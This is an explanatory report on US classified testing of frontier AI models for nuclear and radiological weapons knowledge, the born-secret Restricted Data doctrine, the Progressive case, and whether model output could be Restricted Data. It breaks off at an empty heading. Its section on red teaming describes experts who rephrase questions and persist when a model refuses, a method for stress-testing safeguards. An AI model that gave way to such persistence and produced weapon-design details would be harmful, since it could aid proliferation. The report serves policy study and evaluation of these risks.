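# Classified Testing of Frontier AI Models for Nuclear and Radiological Knowledge

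## What is tested, and by whom

Since April 2024, United States government specialists have questioned commercial AI models on classified computer systems to find out whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The models are trained on much of the public internet and write fluently about reactor physics and explosives, but their developers cannot tell whether an answer about how a nuclear warhead works is garbled public information or a correct detail that the government has kept secret for decades. The people who could tell work in the nuclear weapons programme, and secrecy law limits what they may say about the answer to anyone outside it.

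Anthropic, whose Claude models the government has tested since that date, has described evaluating nuclear risks as "challenging for a private company acting alone". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, wrote in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that without realistic information about threats, a developer struggles to work out how harm would occur, design a test for it, and decide what result should count as dangerous. The Forum was writing about protecting civilian nuclear sites. Weapon design is even more secret, so the difficulty there is presumably greater.

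An AI model's answers about nuclear weapons are harder to check than its answers about other dangerous subjects, because the experts who could confirm them hold their knowledge under government secrecy. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, covertly tested four commercial chatbots on conventional attacks. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, the auditors could not judge the answers alone, so they took them to experts, who confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate.

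### The agency and its laboratories

In the United States, the armed forces deploy nuclear weapons, but a civilian agency, the Department of Energy (DOE), designs and builds them. Within DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) does this work and also tries to stop other countries and terrorist groups from acquiring such weapons. For fiscal year 2027, NNSA asked Congress for $32.80 billion, including $27.44 billion for the American warhead stockpile and $2.39 billion for non-proliferation and counterterrorism (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Testing AI models draws on both sides of NNSA. Specialists can check a model's answers using knowledge from warhead work, and the non-proliferation staff are concerned with who might receive those answers.

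Three national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do most of the scientific work on US nuclear weapons and are known as the "weapons laboratories". Their weapons staff are cleared, meaning the government has authorised them to see classified information, but most employees of AI companies are not. A classified environment is a computer system and workplace that the government has approved for information up to a stated level of secrecy. Classified material may not leave it for an ordinary network, so a tester who wants to compare a model's answer with classified information must bring the model into such an environment. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* that Anthropic believed its work with NNSA in 2024 was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

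In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) warned that adversaries could use AI and other new technologies to "lower the barriers to proliferation", conceal weapons programmes and open new routes to a weapon. It added that the same technologies could improve American detection of such programmes. The Department of Energy's *AI*, an undated web page about its work with the technology, states that DOE, through NNSA, leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk and coordinates with other agencies on chemical and biological threats.

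A second body, a centre in the Department of Commerce, has a more general brief and tests AI models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed such agreements, covering national security risks, in August 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents on nuclear testing predate the latest change and use one of the older names.

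A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The set changes as the field advances, so a test result applies to a particular model at a particular date and not to its successor. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it do what it should not. The red teamers here are people with nuclear expertise who question a model as a would-be weapon builder might, rephrasing and persisting when it refuses.

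Definitions of "uplift" vary. FedScoop defines it as the help that a model gives beyond what the user already knows. A stricter definition counts only the help beyond what the user could get from other sources, including libraries and search engines. A model that paraphrases a physics textbook gives a novice a good deal of uplift by FedScoop's definition but almost none by the stricter one, because the novice could have read the textbook. The stricter definition is the useful one for judging whether releasing a model changes anything.

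### Nuclear and radiological devices

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which atoms that split cause others to split. Very few materials can sustain one. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study that Congress commissioned from an expert committee, names uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as the principal fissile materials of concern. Radiological materials, such as the cobalt-60 and caesium-137 in hospital and industrial equipment, give off harmful radiation but do not explode. A radiological dispersal device, or dirty bomb, scatters such material with an ordinary explosive or by other means. A radiological exposure device leaves it where people will unknowingly receive a dose.

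The National Academies estimate that a crude nuclear device in a major city could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill or cause severe illness, and the conventional explosive would do more harm to people than the radioactive material. The damage would mainly be panic, contaminated property and cleanup costs. The National Academies committee judged terrorists more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear device, however, because radioactive sources are easier to get and the technical knowledge needed is much lower. In 1995 the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a small explosive package containing caesium-137 in a Moscow park. Nobody set it off, and he said he had only wanted to show what his side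 could do.

Much of the knowledge that separates a working nuclear weapon from a failed one is secret, so it makes sense to test whether a model's answers go beyond what is public, which only a cleared specialist can judge. A dirty bomb involves far less secret design knowledge. A model could instead provide practical help, such as with planning and organisation, so the useful test is to compare a person who has the model with one who does not.

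### Material and knowledge

Most specialists hold that the main obstacle to a nuclear bomb is the fissile material. The National Academies committee formally found this to be true for terrorist groups, and added that expertise is not the most significant barrier. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory body of Congress, thought that a small group could possibly design a crude nuclear explosive if somebody supplied the material. Lackner and Kara (2025) take the same view in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*. They think a modern weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but accept that such a group might be able to build a crude device from information already public. For this they rely on Wier and Bunn's (2006) study of how hard the task would be, *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*. States protect weapons-usable material largely with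 guards, barriers and cyber defences, which a person cannot get past by reading alone.

If this is right, it is a reason not to overstate the importance of what a model knows. The Frontier Model Forum drew that conclusion in 2026, suggesting that it may be more appropriate to stress-test the defences of nuclear sites than the capabilities of AI models. The suggestion deserves some caution. The Forum and Lackner and Kara reported on the same series of workshops, which the Forum funded, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The workshops also excluded weapon design, in part because progress on it would have required classified information, so they could not show that a model's knowledge of weapon design adds little. The National Academies finding has a broader basis, but it concerns terrorists and compares obstacles with one another, and a smaller obstacle can still be worth keeping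 in place.

There are reasons to think that knowledge is such an obstacle. The National Academies committee observed that open sources hold plenty of information on crude devices, but its accuracy can be suspect. A group that obtained material would still have to sort good information from bad, and the committee expected an improvised device to be unreliable and prone to accidental detonation. A model that sorted the public record correctly would supply something the record lacks. An older Council on Foreign Relations guide calls acquiring the material the hardest step but lists others, including recruiting experts in many disciplines and obtaining specialised equipment. It cites Iraq, which failed to build a bomb despite ample money, equipment and a dedicated research team. That example is suggestive at best, because the clandestine programme came to light in 1991 and its failure does not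 show which obstacle would have stopped it if left alone.

It is fairly clear, then, that a small group could not use better knowledge of weapon design without material. But a model might help with getting the material. Experts in the workshops that Lackner and Kara describe worried most that models could gather scattered public documents about a nuclear site and draw conclusions from them. They expected models to help mainly with choosing a target and planning, and to make familiar kinds of attack easier rather than create new ones. Attackers would still need physical access to the most dangerous sites. A test confined to weapon design would miss this kind of help.

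A state's position is different because it may own reactors or enrichment plants and can decide to make its own fissile material. It is restrained largely by the risk of discovery. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large, visible plants, whereas the final work of turning material into a weapon can be done in small laboratories. International monitoring has therefore concentrated on material, as both a constraint and a warning sign. The less visible work has depended on skilled people, much of whose knowledge is tacit, meaning practical know-how that manuals do not convey. Allison and Herzog argue that language models may come to replace some of those people. A state would then have fewer specialists to recruit and perhaps less to hide.

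The researchers express the contest between concealment and detection as an index, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), where P is a proliferator's ability to evade detection at time t and D is the ability of other countries to detect it. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, which means the detectors have the advantage. P then grows along an S-shaped curve, because commercial demand drives AI development, while D rises in steps after crises. The researchers chose both starting values themselves to reflect the current consensus, and they offer the index as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast. It shows how the detectors' lead could disappear, but it does not measure what any existing model can do for a weapons programme.

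Allison and Herzog also respond to a sceptical case from the work of another scholar, Montgomery. Weak institutions and the need for tacit knowledge slowed the use of earlier technologies in nuclear programmes, and may slow the use of AI too. They reply that general-purpose AI differs from specialised hardware because most states already have people who use it every day. This answers the point about adoption, but their evidence on whether a chatbot can pass on the know-how of an experienced machinist or weapons engineer consists largely of early assessments and extrapolation.

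### Three questions a test can ask

"Does the model have dangerous nuclear knowledge?" combines three questions that need different tests. A harmless example helps separate them. Suppose a biscuit company guards a secret recipe and wants to know whether an AI model threatens its business.

The company might ask whether the model can reproduce the recipe, which is the recall question. Somebody may have leaked the recipe years ago on a forum that ended up in the training data. To find out, a person who has the true recipe questions the model and compares its answers. Recall is hard to judge because the internet may contain a dozen rival guesses, one of them correct. A model that always picks the correct one reveals more than any single web page did, even though every word of its answer was already public.

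The company might instead ask the derivation question, which is whether the model can work out the recipe even though nobody ever leaked it. The ingredients list on the packet, an oven patent and some food chemistry might together be enough. Lackner and Kara report a similar fear in civilian nuclear security, that models could fill in the blacked-out parts of published documents by combining them with other sources. Filtering secrets out of the training data would not prevent this, because the model could work them out from other material.

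Lastly, testers might ask whether the model speeds up the work of a competent weapons developer, whether or not it reveals classified information. Uplift, in the strict sense, refers to this acceleration. A model could provide it by troubleshooting, writing software and answering questions that would otherwise wait for a consultant. To measure it, testers have to compare people working with and without the model, or ask experts to estimate the difference. The result depends on who the people are, since an engineer in a state programme and a lone amateur will not gain the same amount from the same model.

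The three questions can have different answers. A model might repeat a genuine secret that is useless to anyone without fissile material, which would be a serious breach of secrecy but would add little danger. Another model might contain no secrets and still save a state's engineers a great deal of time on ordinary mathematics and code. Public descriptions of NNSA's work do not show how it divides its effort among the three questions. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation in 2024, told Axios that testing AI's ability to "generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks" was a national security imperative. Anthropic has written about whether models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. Both descriptions concern the content of a model's answers, which best fits recall and derivation, and neither refers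 to comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

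## Restricted Data and the born-secret doctrine

Restricted Data is the legal category for American information about nuclear weapons, the materials that fuel them and the production of nuclear energy. Information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment somebody produces it, even if nobody has marked it as classified. Lawyers call this rule the "born secret" or "born classified" doctrine. Under it, a journalist or student who has never seen classified nuclear information can still create Restricted Data.

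### The definitions of 1946 and 1954

American physicists began to keep nuclear research secret before the government asked them to. According to the history *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers from publication in 1940. One reported that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the substance that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, ruled out graphite and spent the war short of the alternative, heavy water. Supporters of the born-secret doctrine can cite this episode because the graphite result mattered before any official had reviewed it.

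After the war, Congress considered an early draft of the Atomic Energy Act that would have left basic research free and restricted only the related technical information, but nobody could separate the two. One witness told senators that they "run into one another in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet espionage in early 1946 strengthened the case for tight control. The Act that became law that August defined Restricted Data as all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of that material to produce power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

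The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced this law, largely because President Eisenhower and Congress wanted American industry and friendly nations to have civilian reactor technology. The definition that Congress wrote then now stands at section 2014(y) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes. It covers "all data concerning" three subjects:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
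- "the production of special nuclear material", which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy".

The definition of Restricted Data excludes only data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category. In 1954, Congress added the word "design" to the definition. It also replaced "fissionable material" with the broader "special nuclear material", mainly so that the term could cover fuel for fusion reactors. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* show that later amendments relettered the subsection but did not change its wording.

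Release became easier in 1954 because the Commission could now declassify data if publication posed no "undue risk", a test that allows an official to accept a small risk for the sake of a benefit. But the scope of the category hardly changed. Its definition depends only on subject matter, regardless of who produced the information, whether the government owns it, whether disclosing it would do any harm, or whether it has already been published.

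### How information enters the category

Most American secrets are classified under a different system, which presidents have set up by executive order. Information is unclassified until an authorised official, known as an original classifier, examines it and decides that it meets the criteria in the order. The system applies only to information that the government owns or controls, so a private citizen's own ideas ordinarily fall outside it.

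Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is classified by law from the moment it is created, before any official reviews it. Suppose a chemist with no government connections works out, at home, a new and practical way to make weapons-usable material. If her notes fall within the definition, they are Restricted Data as she writes them. DOE, which inherited this part of the Commission's work in 1977, may later conclude that the notes fit the definition, but in theory this only recognises a status they already had. She has broken no law by having the idea, but she may not pass it to anyone who lacks authority to receive it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* points out that she might not even have the right to keep her own notes, since she has no clearance.

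In practice, DOE has not always applied the doctrine so literally. Under procedures from the 1960s and 1970s, researchers could work openly on most new methods of separating isotopes until the work showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material. According to the history, such information becomes classified only at "adolescence". DOE's 1998 regulations went further, requiring the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine personally and in writing that privately generated information was Restricted Data before officials could treat it as such. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for information on a laser process for separating isotopes.

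The 1998 regulations also told officials not to classify information where there was significant doubt about the need. This is hard to reconcile with the born-secret doctrine, under which the information is already secret by law and officials have no decision to make about classifying it. According to the history, it is also doubtful whether the Act allows that much discretion. A private author has little way of knowing in advance whether officials will follow the doctrine or the regulations.

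### How information leaves it

The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the section that follows it set out how information can leave the Restricted Data category. Their text still refers to the Commission, though DOE now exercises the powers described here. The simplest route is declassification, in which DOE finds that it can publish the data without undue risk and the data become public. If the data relate mainly to the military use of weapons, DOE and the Department of Defense must decide together, and the President settles any disagreement.

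DOE and the Department of Defense can also jointly remove data from the Restricted Data category if the data relate mainly to the military use of weapons and the ordinary rules for defence secrets can protect them adequately. The data are then called Formerly Restricted Data but, despite the name, remain classified. Military personnel can see them with their military clearances, without the special clearance that nuclear information otherwise requires, but stricter limits on sharing them with other countries still apply. Similarly, DOE and the Director of National Intelligence can move information about foreign nuclear programmes into the ordinary classification system.

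Since 2013, DOE and the Department of Defense have been allowed to return weapon-design information to the Restricted Data category if the reasons for removing it no longer apply and its return serves national security. For decades, however, officials read the Act as forbidding them to make information secret again once DOE had fully declassified it. By the early 1980s they regretted some earlier releases, partly because of India's 1974 nuclear explosion, and in 1981 Congress let DOE restrict certain declassified design information under a separate label, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information.

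A correct weapon detail remains Restricted Data even if it leaks or appears on a public website, unless DOE has declassified it or removed it from that category.

### Offences and injunctions

The main offences, in the U.S. Code sections *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Receipt of Restricted Data*, differ mostly in the state of mind a prosecutor must prove.

| Conduct | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
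|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it, lawfully or not | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, or a $100,000 fine with or without a shorter term |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who has it, lawfully or not | Reason to believe that somebody will use it to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
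| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, or a $100,000 fine with or without a shorter term |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Present and former federal employees, service members, contractors and licensees | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are Restricted Data and the recipient lacks authority | $12,500 fine |

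Attempting or conspiring to communicate or acquire Restricted Data carries the same penalties as doing so. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges for communicating or acquiring it.

The offence in the second row poses the main risk to a private author with no hostile purpose. "Reason to believe" is a lower standard than intent, and it concerns what other people will do with the data. Unlike the offence for government insiders, this offence does not expressly require the author to realise that the information is Restricted Data, though a court might well read in that requirement.

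The government can also act before anyone publishes. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2280, the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction when DOE judges that a person has violated the Act or is about to. The government used this power against a magazine in 1979.

### United States v. Progressive

Private parties had generally complied with the Commission's requests before then. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, at the Commission's request, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their research on uranium centrifuges when the Commission asked them to.

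In February 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine based in Madison, Wisconsin. *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, says Morland interviewed scientists and DOE employees and put together what he learned.

The magazine itself brought the article to the government's attention. Warren (1979), the trial judge, wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that the managing editor sent a copy to DOE on 27 February and asked officials to verify its technical accuracy. Two officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On 2 March one of them offered to help the magazine rewrite those passages so that the rest could be published. The magazine's lawyer replied on 7 March that it would publish unless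 a court stopped it. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Warren temporarily barred publication of the disputed material.

*The Progressive* argued that the article contained only what a diligent searcher could find, and that other countries already had or could get the information. The government replied that much of the material had never appeared in public. It further argued that even where individual facts were public, the danger lay in setting out "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this view, the government may treat a combination of public facts as secret if disclosing it would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

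Warren accepted most of this. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had censored in 1950, said under oath for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the manuscript. Warren found that public sources suggested several possible designs, but that none correctly described the type used in American weapons. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in separating relevant information from irrelevant. To show what a capable person can learn from open material, he cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

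Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because that took a large industrial base and many scientists. He worried that it might help a "medium size nation" avoid dead ends and build one faster. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had left a seemingly elementary point out of their equation for a chain reaction, and that nobody noticed for about a year. Warren was in effect describing uplift to a state, measured in time saved. The evidence for it came from sworn statements by experts who disagreed sharply, and he turned down a suggestion that he appoint his own expert panel.

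The Supreme Court had recognised in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that the government might stop a publication that revealed troop movements in wartime, and Warren thought technical details of a hydrogen bomb were comparable. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. That study was historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute covered it. The deciding factor for him was the "disparity of risk", meaning that a wrong ruling against the magazine would do repairable damage to press freedom, while a wrong ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war.

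Even so, Warren followed a suggestion from the Federation of American Scientists and offered to send the dispute to five mediators with security clearances, including two weapons scientists and two media representatives. The Federation had warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, might one day raise the same conflict. The parties did not settle, and Warren issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until a full trial. To his knowledge, it was the first order of its kind against a publication in American history.

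No full trial followed. Other newspapers published the secret information, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), so no higher court ruled on whether Warren was right.

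### John Aristotle Phillips

In 1976, three years before the Progressive case, a Princeton physics undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips used public information to design a simpler weapon, an atomic bomb, on paper. Phillips, who described himself as an average or below-average student, wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium, and reasoned that if he could do it, "almost any intelligent person could". The case does not prove that the knowledge is easy to acquire, though people often cite it as proof, because nobody built or tested the design, and a design on paper can look sound and still fail. His conclusion about plutonium fits the view of most specialists that material is the main obstacle.

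Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified Phillips's paper and made it illegal to distribute under the Act. The claim needs more support, because their post names no official, order or date. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* does not mention Phillips among its examples of disputes over privately generated Restricted Data, although it covers episodes from before and after 1976. This does not disprove the claim, because the history does not present its examples as a complete list.

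The word "classified" is also ambiguous. If the paper contained Restricted Data, then under the doctrine it was secret when Phillips wrote it, without any official having to classify it. An official might have told him so, or might only have asked him to keep the paper to himself. Those two actions have different legal weight, so it would be unwise to treat the Phillips case as a precedent until somebody produces the determination.

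### The constitutional dispute

Because the First Amendment protects speech and the press, US courts strongly presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. *The Progressive* argued that a restraint was particularly hard to justify when the country was at peace and the government was guessing about the harm. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, added that national security depends on open and informed public debate about nuclear weapons, which secrecy hinders.

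The objection to born secrecy itself is broader than the objection to one injunction. Under an executive order, someone must look at particular information and decide that it needs protection. The Atomic Energy Act covers whole subjects in advance, including conclusions that a private person reaches alone from public books. Two early critics of the 1946 Act, quoted in the history, thought its information rules resembled "the practice of magic among the most primitive of tribes".

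The government argues that a new discovery about nuclear weapons might be so important that officials could not safely wait to find, study and classify it, because by then it might have spread irreversibly. The statute also softens the doctrine. Generating Restricted Data is not itself a crime, and the general offence of communicating it requires intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or reason to believe the data will be used that way. Congress directed officials to review the category continuously and to encourage the spread of scientific information.

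It is unclear how much the "reason to believe" requirement protects an author. Zhang and Henderson criticize Warren for treating the publisher's state of mind as established once he had found the information potentially harmful. That is a fair reading of his brief reasoning on the point. But he also found that officials had told the editors twice in early March that publication would help other countries. An author without such a warning would be in a stronger position, at least if a court required proof of what the author actually knew.

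People usually cite the Progressive ruling for the doctrine, but it supports less than they tend to assume. Warren found that the article contained vital concepts absent from the public literature and that its publication would cause irreparable harm. He added that this harm would have justified an injunction even if no statute had authorised one. He did not hold that the government may suppress any statement that falls within the definition of Restricted Data. A court could accept all of this reasoning and still strike down an injunction against a harmless calculation about reactor fuel. Experts whom Warren called wise and patriotic also disputed his prediction of harm at the time.

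The central constitutional question, whether the government may punish or restrain a private person for communicating nuclear information derived entirely from public sources, remains open. No appellate court decided it in the Progressive litigation, and the district judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the case was the only lawsuit the government had brought over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply.

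Several narrower questions are also unsettled. Warren found that some of Morland's concepts were not public, so he did not have to decide how much new synthesis turns public facts into a secret. He also did not decide whether a court could forbid publication of Restricted Data that anyone can already read. The government dropped its case once the data was public, which suggests that it saw little point in continuing, but dropping the case did not settle the law. A prosecution would be difficult for another reason, because the jury would have to consider whether the author had reason to believe that the data would cause injury, and the best evidence of the data's importance would itself be classified.

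## Whether AI-written text can be Restricted Data

Because the definition of Restricted Data depends only on subject matter, it may cover text that no human being wrote. Zhang and Henderson argue that it does, and that a model's developer could be liable for what the model writes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Information about weapon design is Restricted Data whatever its origin.
2. A model can combine public facts so as to reveal something new, as Howard Morland did in his 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb.
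3. Some of what a model writes may therefore be Restricted Data.
4. A model that gives such text to a user communicates it.
5. A developer that has publicly warned of this danger had "reason to believe" that the information could harm the United States.
6. The developer may therefore have committed the offence of communicating Restricted Data.

Their confidence varies, from saying that an answer with bomb instructions "may well" break the law to seeing a "high chance" of liability even if the model drew only on public sources. The case that such text can be Restricted Data is considerably stronger than the case that anyone commits a crime when a model produces it.

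As of October 2026, DOE, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the courts do not appear to have said publicly whether a model's output can be Restricted Data, though a little-noticed letter or guidance document could exist. DOE's rules for managing Restricted Data, as they stood in August 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, do not mention AI. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), DOE's last rewrite of those rules, added a section on computer output, but that section concerns what people print from classified systems.

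Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and a clear process for testing models. They argue that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but not for the smaller developers who will reach the same capabilities later. They also think the Atomic Energy Act may preempt state laws. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons that their models helped create, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that federal law may already preempt the nuclear part of such a law. However, the Act does not cover chemical or biological weapons, which the bill also addressed.

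### Whether the text is "data"

The statute and DOE's regulation both firmly support the claim that origin does not matter. The regulation applies to any individual or company that generates information that could be Restricted Data. A developer cannot escape the rules by showing that its training data contained no secrets. It is less clear whether anyone "generates" an answer that a user requested and a model composed. That question affects who has duties under the regulation, but the statutory definition can cover the text even if the question is unresolved.

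DOE's procedure can handle an occasional private invention, but not a chatbot that writes new text for strangers all day. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have to rule in writing on any privately generated answer. DOE must then publish a notice, though the notice need not reveal any details, according to the text of the rule on FindLaw. Few precedents are known. Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, at first described a decision about the SILEX process for enriching uranium as unique, but corrected itself after the head of DOE's classification office recalled at least one other case, also about separating isotopes with lasers.

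But the same regulation presumes that new information fitting the definition is Restricted Data until the Director of DOE's Office of Classification decides. It is not obvious whether this presumption applies at once to an answer that a private chatbot gives a private user, or whether officials must wait for the Secretary's determination. That determination is reserved for information that people in the United States generate without a government contract, so the ordinary presumption probably covers text that a developer produces while working for an agency.

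The comparison with Morland is weaker on the facts than on the law. The judge in the Progressive case gave weight to Morland's skill in sorting his material, and Zhang and Henderson do not show that a model has done anything similar. Their claim is a reasonable forecast, based on their reasoning that models are approaching the ability of an undergraduate physicist such as John Aristotle Phillips. On the law, DOE's rules already provide for classifying a compilation of items. But the rules would also keep many answers from being classified, because the Director may not classify new information that is widely available in the open literature if it falls in a subject area that DOE has already declassified.

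A plausible but false answer from a model is probably not Restricted Data. The Department of Energy defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge", and a false statement about a warhead is neither a fact nor knowledge. People do speak of bad data, but a definition that included falsehoods would make spy novels and amateur bomb designs Restricted Data.

The fact that a statement is false might be Restricted Data even if the statement is not. German physicists in 1940 would have benefited from learning that their graphite measurement was wrong. Similarly, a model's mistake may be harmless while an expert's correction of it is secret. An uncleared person therefore cannot simply ask an expert whether an alarming answer is safe to share.

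### Who communicates, and what they must know

The main offence in the U.S. Code applies to "whoever" has possession of, access to or control over Restricted Data and communicates it to "any individual or person". Zhang and Henderson write as though the model communicates the data and could be held liable. They must mean the developer, because a court cannot fine or imprison software.

The developer made the system that wrote the answer and controls the computers it runs on, but no employee chose the words or saw them before the user did. The developer does not closely resemble a magazine editor, who decides to print a particular article, or a telephone company, which carries conversations it did not write. A court could reasonably find that the developer communicated the text or that nobody did. Reading the answer is an offence only if the user sought it with hostile intent. A user who forwards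 it to someone else has plainly communicated it.

Whoever communicates the information must also have the required state of mind, and Zhang and Henderson's argument is weakest on this point. They note that Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They argue that if the government showed that a model had revealed a new combination of nuclear concepts, it would not be hard to claim that the developer had reason to believe the information "could be injurious".

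The statute requires reason to believe that "such data will be utilized" to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. A developer's general warning about future models does not meet this requirement because it is not about any particular data or use. If such warnings were enough, developers would have a reason to stop giving them, and the government would know less.

A developer may be liable even if nobody on its staff knows that an answer is accurate. "Reason to believe" depends on what a sensible person would have concluded from the facts, so ignoring obvious signs may not protect a company. A malicious user can intend to help a foreign government while being unsure whether the information is accurate, and the statute also punishes attempts. But for an ordinary developer, not knowing whether an answer is accurate is a strong defence, because someone who cannot tell a secret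 from a guess has little basis for predicting what anyone will do with it.

That defence would weaken quickly if the government told the developer what it had found. In 1979 officials warned *The Progressive*'s editors before publication, and the judge relied on this. DOE could likewise warn a developer, then ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction if the developer kept the model available unchanged. Zhang and Henderson add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine the outputs. This seems a more likely use of the Act than a prosecution over an answer that nobody had noticed.

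### The First Amendment

The strength of the constitutional objection to an injunction would depend on which part of the system the government tried to restrain. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider how American courts might treat limits on AI. They favour such limits, and they discuss licensing and research secrecy more than models' answers to nuclear questions. They expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms people write to train and run a model, because engineers read and discuss them, but not the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves.

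Mark and Scher rely for this distinction on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which a researcher challenged export licensing of his encryption program. He won because people used the program's source code to exchange ideas, but the appeals court declined to treat object code, the version written for machines, as speech. They compare weights to object code because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They note that *Bernstein* does not bind other courts and that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

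They expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it, and to reject the idea that the model has its own rights. Readers have an interest too, and the Supreme Court has protected foreign propaganda for the sake of Americans who wanted to receive it. On this view, a student who asks a model to explain nuclear physics has First Amendment rights in the answer even though no person wrote it.

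A ban on answers about weapon design would restrict speech because of its subject, so courts would ask whether the ban was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An order stopping publication in advance would have to meet the harder test of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which Mark and Scher discuss, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. That ruling would help the government defend a ban on answers. A verified, working design would also give it a good argument for stopping publication, but a general suspicion that a model might produce one would not. An order to filter certain answers would be much easier to defend than an order to withdraw a general-purpose model, which would also stop an enormous amount of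 lawful speech.

The government might find it easier to restrain the weights, at least if Mark and Scher are right. They cite an Arizona engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions. He argued that code is speech, but in 2008 the court let the indictment stand. Mark and Scher take this and similar rulings as evidence that courts will accept limits on what software does. But if the government restrained weights because of the nuclear text they could produce, it would be objecting to content, and the comparison with the engineer's software would be less useful.

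Zhang and Henderson's argument is also in tension with Mark and Scher's. Zhang and Henderson think weights may be Restricted Data because nuclear information is embedded in them, while Mark and Scher think weights fall outside the First Amendment because they are instructions to a machine. The more closely weights resemble a stored document, the stronger Zhang and Henderson's case becomes and the weaker Mark and Scher's. A compressed magazine article is unreadable without software too, and few people would say that compressing it removes its constitutional protection. The government could still win by showing that the stored information was as dangerous as a bomb design, but it could not avoid the First Amendment question just by pointing out that weights are numbers.

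### Four hard cases

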